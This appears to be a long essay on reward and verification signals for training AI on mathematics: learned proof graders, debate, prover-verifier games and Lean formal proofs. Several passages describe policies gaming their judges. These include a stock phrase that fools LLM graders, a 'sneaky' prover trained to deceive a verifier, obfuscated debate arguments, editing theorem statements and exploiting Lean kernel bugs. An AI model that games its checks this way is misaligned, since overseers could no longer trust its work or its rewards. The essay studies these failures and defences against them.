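| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
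|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The formula gives a higher reward for admitting that a proof failed than for claiming that it succeeded, and a good proof gets a higher reward than either. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is not quite the same as honesty. A prover that reports a real flaw the verifier missed gets 0.76, but would have gotten 1.00 by leaving it out. The formula also doesn't reward expressing moderate doubt. If a proof must be either right or fatally flawed, and the prover estimates a 60% chance that it is right, claiming full marks gives the highest expected reward.

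As the prover improves, its errors become subtler, so the verifier needs new labels to keep detecting them. At first, people labelled proofs with the help of the verifier's critiques. In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The verifier writes several critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier examines each reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a score of 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. When checked, the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgment.

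Repetition helps because a verifier that notices a flaw only 5% of the time has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of noticing it at least once in 64 independent readings. False alarms accumulate in the same way, which is why a meta-verifier is needed. If each reading wrongly reports a fault in a valid proof 5% of the time, only 4% of valid proofs would get through 64 readings without a reported fault. More readings don't help with a flaw that the verifier never notices.

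People still entered the process at many points:

| Stage | What people contributed |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Contest problems and the criteria for a good proof |
| Training the verifier | Expert scores for sampled proofs |
| Training the meta-verifier | Expert marks for the verifier's criticism |
| Early rounds of relabelling | Expert labels, aided by the verifier |
| Last two rounds | Checks on the quality of the automatic labels |
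| Final evaluation | Expert marks for the contest proofs |

For its hardest tests, the system began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 critiques. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. They also judged that it solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and gave it partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. The 2024 contests took place about a year before the model appeared, so its pretraining data may have included some solutions.

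LGS argued that a model acting as grader adds only what it already knows, so progress can go only as far as people can annotate. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports the first claim, since the prover judged proofs poorly and training on experts' marks produced a better grader. It weakens the second, because a grader trained on a limited number of marks scored many proofs that no expert had read. These were all contest problems, though, where experts could still check the grader's work.

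### When most of the proofs are wrong

A judge can score well on a balanced test and still accept mostly wrong answers on hard problems. Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs for difficult open questions and 1% of them are right. A judge accepts 95% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. It accepts 95 of the 100 right proofs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the accepted proofs are right.

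The generation-verification gap here is 15 points, so the judge is useful. A mathematician who reads only the proofs it accepts has about one-seventeenth as much to read.

The share of accepted proofs that are right depends mainly on how rarely the judge accepts a wrong one. Even if the judge accepted all 100 right proofs, that share would rise to just 17%. For it to reach 95%, the judge could accept only about one wrong proof in 2,000.

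A second judge with the same error rates would raise the figure from 16% to 78% if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, but would leave it at 16% if both judges made the same mistakes. Real cases fall between these two, and repeated readings by one model can be close to the second. In the Open Proof Corpus tests described earlier, taking the majority of five readings improved a judge's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

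If the same judge assigned rewards in training, most of the rewarded proofs would be wrong at the start, and training could reinforce whatever features earned them rewards. The judge could still seem much better suited to this use, because a right proof is 19 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

### How policies exploit judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across an extreme case by accident while training a policy with a large Qwen model as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only a stock phrase for introducing a solution. The judge kept marking these responses as correct.

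They then gave ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and opening phrases, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Some open models accepted more than 70% of them, and GPT-4o accepted up to 35%. On the one general-knowledge set, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted each of the ten responses at most about 4% of the time. Even a 4% error rate could matter in training, as the earlier experiments with faulty checkers showed.

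This happened even though the judges were given the right answer. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and neither asking the judge to reason first nor taking a majority of several verdicts was a reliable defence. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. One possible reason is that a judge given the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference answer, and fails to check the response. A judge of open-ended proofs has less evidence to check against, and Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

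Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges rejected nearly all the empty responses, including phrases that were not in the training data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human judgments of ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.90). The larger judge still accepted some empty responses about 5% of the time on one set of questions.

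Retraining a judge against a fixed kind of attack doesn't show that it would resist a policy that keeps searching for new ones. DeepSeek addresses this more directly by updating the verifier on the prover's latest proofs. Another option is to train a model to fool the judge and then train the judge on that model's attacks.

### Can a weak judge check a strong prover?

Some results in computer science suggest that a judge may still be useful when it is much less capable than the model it judges. Imagine that a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, randomly swaps them or leaves them alone, shows them again, and asks whether they changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right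 20 times in a row. Enough correct answers will therefore convince the colour-blind person that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a fast verifier can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run, by questioning a very powerful but untrusted prover. The theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the computation, so it doesn't carry over to tasks in which some steps consist of asking a person a question, such as whether a contract clause is clear.

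Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried a version of the idea using models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. In each round, a small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A much larger prover then played two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. Solutions from both roles then helped train the next verifier.

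Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate and stayed readable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, found the final solutions about as easy to check as those the model wrote before this training. A prover trained only to get right answers eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them.

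That prover reached higher accuracy, however, and this accuracy gap is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The system's accuracy did not fall, but its developers had not yet measured the benefit for human readers.

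Whether training worked depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, which is a reason to be cautious about models that judge themselves.

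The verifier's labels came from known answers, which also determined which solutions counted as right or wrong for each role. Once trained, the verifier doesn't need those answers. But anyone using it on open problems would be assuming that what it learned from problems with known answers carries over to problems without them.

### Letting two models argue

Debate relies on an opposing model, rather than an answer key, to expose errors. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, with the winner getting the reward. The judge may not be able to follow the whole question but can often settle the small point that the models end up disputing. If one model says that 17 × 24 = 418 because 350 + 68 = 418, the other can point out that this assumes 17 × 20 = 350, and the judge only has to check that product.

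*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that debate can reduce the human effort needed to check a long task. For a task of T steps, some of which require human judgment, debater A writes out all the steps, debater B names one it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If the judgments are consistent and both debaters can predict them, the honest debater can always win with about T log T effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on T.

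Human judges disagree, so in a second theorem A states probabilities. In a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, A might leave out a study and state that 75% of people would consider its methods flawed. If B objects, the judge asks a group of raters and checks whether roughly 75% agree. The number of judgments now grows with K², where K measures how much the final result changes when these probabilities change slightly. The right side wins with a probability of at least 60%, and repeating the debate can increase this.

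"The same number" can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The theorem describes how the number of samples grows, and a practical version would need far fewer. The assumptions matter more than the sample count. Someone must be able to write the entire argument in steps that people could in principle check, and people must judge each step well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the problem of judges who are systematically wrong about some questions.

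### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work. In recursive debate, debater A splits a claim into a few smaller claims, debater B picks one to dispute, and A splits that one again. If each round halves the argument, about 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to one. But B has to know which part to dispute, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could keep their opponents from knowing. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

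The standard example uses a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. Debater A claims that N is prime. To support this, A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that N is not prime, so debater B knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. B can only guess and will usually pick a range that is empty, so A usually wins with a false claim.

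In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of looking for the flaw. A must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of the ten ranges contains a factor, B can give each claim a probability of 90%. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't exploit B's uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that B can always find probabilities good enough to keep A's expected gain small, with not too much more effort than A.

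However, B can also defeat some honest arguments by assigning low probabilities. An honest A is sure to do well only if the argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its parts have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

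Ordinary proofs are much less stable, because a single false step can ruin them. If a claim depends on all of q smaller claims, ρ is as large as q. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest A shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level, so for a proof of T steps it falls to about 1/(qT). By the theorem's bound, B would need more work to estimate probabilities to that precision than to check all T steps. The method is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than to proofs.

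An early version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Debate also assumes that the two models are about equally capable and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider these assumptions unrealistic and look for methods that need only one prover. No such method can work for every task that relies on human judgments, because the result may depend on every judgment being correct. But if changing the result requires changing more than 5% of the judgments, a dishonest prover must falsify more than 5% of them, and 100 random checks would miss every false one less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues extend these spot checks to tasks in which later questions depend on earlier answers,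 where the prover could otherwise change its answers after seeing what the judge wants to check. The method still doesn't cover proofs in which every step matters, because one wrong judgment could change the result.

Experiments with debate, which Kirchner and colleagues review up to 2024, have given mixed but fairly encouraging results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that arguments between people did not help judges with limited time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was dishonest half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models only to be persuasive, without using known answers, and the models' debates helped both people and weaker models judge correctly. Most of these experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so a well-chosen quotation could settle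 the question. A judge of a difficult proof, however, can already read every line and needs help understanding it.

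## Does a formal proof checker supply the missing ground truth?

If a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every line without understanding any of it. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its verdicts follow from fixed logical rules and don't depend on any model's judgment. LGS accepted from the start that formal proofs can be checked exactly, but doubted that models could easily translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. By late 2026, models could do this on a very large scale, but it was still hard to ensure that a formal statement meant what its author intended.

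### How Lean checks a proof

Every statement in Lean is a type, which works like a specification, and a proof is an object that meets the specification. A complete theorem can fit on one line:

theorem product : 17 * 24 = 408 := rfl

The statement comes before ":=" and the proof comes after it. The proof is "rfl", short for reflexivity, which asserts that the two sides compute to the same value. Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof must pass, does the computation and accepts the proof. It would reject the same line with 418 in place of 408.

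Longer proofs combine shorter ones. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If h is such a function and a is a proof of A, then "h a" is a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of the whole expression from its parts and compares it with the statement being proved. If any part has the wrong type, the kernel rejects the whole expression.

People and models usually write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and other programs turn the tactics into these expressions. A mistake in those programs does no harm as long as the kernel catches it.

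Lean would reject the lucky calculation 350 + 58 = 408, because a proof that relies on 17 × 20 = 350 must also prove that equation, which is false. Lean therefore checks the steps as well as the conclusion, but only for validity. A proof with a thousand pointless steps passes if they are all valid. Lean also doesn't check any English reasoning the model wrote before the formal proof.

Proofs in Lean can cite earlier theorems, most of them from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and has more than 700 contributors. Lean therefore relies on a good deal of human work as well as its logical rules.

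### How a verdict becomes a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof of the given statement and 0 otherwise. Its advantage over a model that judges proofs is greatest on hard problems. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong proofs and correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs it accepts can be wrong. Lean avoids this problem if it accepts no wrong proofs. A policy that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, and Lean will identify it. But if every rollout in a group fails, the group provides no training signal.

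In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system that writes Lean proofs. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, one tactic at a time, much as AlphaZero searches for a move, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, so nobody had to supply answers. Some translations were bound to be unfaithful, but AlphaProof could still learn from them, because Lean can correctly check a proof of a formal statement whether or not the statement matches the original problem.

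At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. During the contest, it generated variations of the problems and trained on them. Some solutions took up to three days.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. To train it, a general-purpose model split theorems into lemmas and wrote Lean outlines with gaps, which a smaller prover filled. The main model learned from the assembled proofs. DeepSeek then trained it with GRPO, giving each attempt a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if it didn't. Early in this stage, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping the planned lemmas. The largest version proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly contest problems. Even with this exact reward, it proved only 49 of 658 harder problems from the Putnam competition.

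### What is public about the 2026 models

Google and DeepSeek described the rewards for those two provers in some detail. For the general-purpose models behind the late-2026 results, the public evidence is mostly the proofs themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the company's October results to an internal frontier model and points readers to the accompanying Lean code. Anthropic had Claude write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

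These proofs show that the models write Lean very well. They don't show whether training used Lean's verdicts as rewards, or how much of the models' skill came from answer keys, learned graders or pretraining, because a finished Lean file would look the same in each case.

A model can also use Lean without being trained on its output. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) imagine AI systems that write formal proofs as they work and use Lean to discard faulty reasoning. Lean then serves as an exact critic in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo.

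### Getting mathematics into Lean

Translating a proof by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of work in total. Autoformalization, in which AI does the translation, became practical in 2026. Hales lists the main steps. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, but people had to help whenever the AI got stuck. In March 2026, it announced a formal proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions, about 500,000 lines long before pruning. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September 2026.

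Petropolitan, who gave up on translating a single integral in the spring of 2025, had expected a solution within a year or two, which was about right.

An accepted Lean file can still be misleading. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about such a file. They appear in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

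### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a statement, since statements don't have to be true, but it won't accept a proof of it.

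That mistake makes the theorem impossible to prove, so people would soon notice it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 17 − 24 is 0 and Lean accepts 17 − 24 + 24 = 24. A formula copied from a paper can therefore change meaning without causing an error.

An expert can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Another company, Axiom, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

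Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the correctness of Axiom's statement is that its system proved it. If a definition left a group off the list of finite simple groups, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. The proof is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, an extra entry would not prevent a proof.

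Using AI to compare the statements hasn't been reliable either. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations, and had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users quickly found serious faults. Lean had checked the proofs correctly, but they proved the wrong statements. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, one of the critics, could not find one without a fatal error.

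### Does the code compile?

Compiling means running Lean on all the files, which can take more computing power than a mathematician has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in principle do anything, including delete his files.

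A Lean file that compiles doesn't necessarily prove its theorem. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on the rest first, and the file still compiles, though with a warning. They can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, someone who declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line.

### Does the code prove that statement?

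A proof can appear to prove the right statement but actually prove a different one with the same name. A file with millions of lines might redefine a term or change the meaning of a symbol somewhere. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, regardless of intent.

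For such proofs it recommends Comparator. The user supplies a short challenge file containing the trusted statement, with "sorry" in place of a proof, and Comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, including that the kernel is correct.

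A developer who uses Lean for rewards needs the same precautions. If the policy could edit the theorem statement, it might learn to replace a hard theorem with an easy one. Keeping the statement in a file that the policy can't change prevents this.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. It was wrong, but it contained no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

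The bug concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If a parameter was not used in the objects of the type, it was left out of the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and obtain a proof of "False", from which every statement follows. De Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

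The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. The disproof's invalid expression was hidden in a form that this version accepted. Using two checkers makes accidental errors much less likely to go undetected, but it offers less protection against a person or search process looking for an invalid proof that both accept.

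Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames a design that puts too much into the kernel. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura in effect replied two days later, reporting that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for using a second kernel, although people went looking for these bugs, and nobody had tried to publish false theorems that relied on them.

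AI has made such bugs easier to find. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a different one, which Lean's developers fixed days before the Collatz episode. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) notes that this bug did not affect checks made with Comparator.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. This is reassuring about finished models, but during training a policy could find a bug by accident. If one rollout in many millions triggered a bug like the Collatz one, it would earn the full reward, and the same trick would work on every other problem.

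### What do OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew the next day did not.

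This is very weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three withdrawals were due to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. If Lean made no difference, one error would still have a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without Lean code. If the withdrawals were treated as three separate errors, the chance of all three being in such manuscripts would be 17%, which is still not strong evidence.

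The two groups of manuscripts probably differed in other ways too. OpenAI didn't choose at random which results to formalize, and some subjects are much harder to formalize in Lean than others. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about Weil classes, which are closely related to the Hodge conjecture, and Mathlib lacks some of the definitions needed even to state that conjecture. Formalizing may also have exposed errors that OpenAI corrected before publication. Counting withdrawals would miss those errors, as well as any that nobody has found.

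In a controlled test, researchers would formalize a random half of a set of finished manuscripts and have experts search the whole set for errors.

Having Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean checked the main result. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard expected the remaining tests to succeed, but many of the files had not yet gone through them.

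### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments and no accompanying paper. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. His method relies on polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as (x − 1)⁵ does at x = 1. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea that the chain should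 grow like the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. In *Quanta Magazine*, Konstantin Kakaes described months of repeated work with expert guidance and contrasted it with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Torres (2026) summarises that account and other early reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

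A day after the release, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which they went through Buzzard's four questions and declared full confidence in the proof.

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts had vetted the definition, which was already in Mathlib | It states the classical hypothesis |
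| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version | An exact match |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers examined the exported proof | They accepted it |

The statement is short enough to read: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding s = 1 doesn't weaken the classical hypothesis, because the zeta function is infinite there, not zero.

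Checking such a large proof was surprisingly quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The older versions of con-leche and the related checker con-ron that came with Lean couldn't process one of the types in the proof, and they neither accepted nor rejected it.

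On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version with only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with AI help, but the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't yet prove, so people still have no complete proof they can read.

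The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. This appeal is easier to test than most, since anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can rerun con-leche. But Friedman is right that rerunning a program doesn't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true.

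### What the proof means for the 2025 forecast

The proof would directly refute LGS's forecast only if Anthropic had trained Claude mainly on questions and answers supplied by people, and we can't tell that from the Lean files. If many of the rewards in its training came from Lean's verdicts, the forecast never applied to Claude.

The proof is much stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the forecast. LGS treated formal proof as a narrow exception to the lack of reliable checks, and used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem far beyond anything that people could annotate. But the Riemann hypothesis fell within that exception, because several programs checked the proof's 17 million lines within days, which no person could have done.

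The proof's implications for training are less clear. Alpöge chose the approach, built on a simpler case that he and Claude had worked out, and recognised promising lines of attack. How far Claude would have got without that guidance is unknown. Claude may have learned the necessary skills from Lean rewards, easier problems with known answers, or the number theory in its pretraining data. To separate these sources, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without Lean rewards and compare their proofs.

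Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose reaction appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, draws the stronger conclusion that the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. He points out that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. His conclusion is plausible if training on exact tests produced the skill, but a proof that passes an exact test is not itself evidence that the model learned to find it through such training.

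### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Many of OpenAI's results came with both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the code may provide no reason to trust the paper's argument. Their simplest example asks for a proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, it found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the argument it checked was not the one they had written.

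They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that some solutions, under an outside force, become infinite in a finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The difference comes from an infinite sum over wave frequencies. Taking m derivatives multiplies the part of the function with frequency k by about |k|ᵐ, and another operation in the step contributes one more factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its part at frequency k is at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms of the sum shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size r is proportional to r, so the sum behaves like Σ 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate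 that requires an extra derivative, and its terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

By this calculation, the paper's bound is fine, but Lean didn't check it. In a second example, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

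That concession resolves much of the worry for readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true. Avigad and colleagues think there is little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also agree that many of OpenAI's papers differ from the accompanying Lean code in subtle or significant ways. Alpöge avoided this mismatch by publishing no written proof, but that left readers without an explanation.

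Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, where r = 1/(n + 1). If there is no such n, the text is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse it. Deciding whether such an n exists for every possible equation is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can perform. Lean doesn't flag a missing n, because it defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0.

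This theorem rules out only a translator that succeeds on every text. A translator might still succeed on the texts mathematicians write, where authors normally show that an object exists before they use it. Human translators can't decide every case either.

The mismatch matters more for training. If a developer rewards the Lean proof itself, the policy learns from the argument that Lean checked. But if the policy writes proofs in English and earns a reward whenever a second model can turn them into accepted Lean proofs, the bad factorisation above would earn the full reward. Suppose 10% of the English proofs are sound, and the second model succeeds with 70% of the sound ones and repairs 30% of the unsound ones. Then only about 21% of the rewarded proofs are sound, even though Lean made no mistakes.

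A more capable translator could make this worse because it would repair more errors, just as a stronger completer in Math-Shepherd can recover from a bad step. Requiring the translator to formalize each English step separately, as LeanPRM does, would make such repairs easier to detect. But it would also mark some sound steps as wrong because their translations fail, an error Claude Opus 5 often found among LeanPRM's negative labels.

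## What can give feedback outside mathematics and code?

Lean can check a proof because someone has stated the theorem exactly and the rules of logic don't change. Nobody can state as exactly what a sound diagnosis, a legal opinion or an explanation of a war must contain. Yet people often ask models for such things. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended, such as advice, explanation and creative writing. Doctors, lawyers and historians have already written a great deal about open-ended questions in their fields, and some of the methods that need the fewest resources use that text as feedback.

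### Rewarding chains that predict a text

Suppose a dataset pairs each question with an answer that a person wrote. A developer can reward a chain of thought for making that answer more probable:

r = log p(answer | question, chain) − log p(answer | question).

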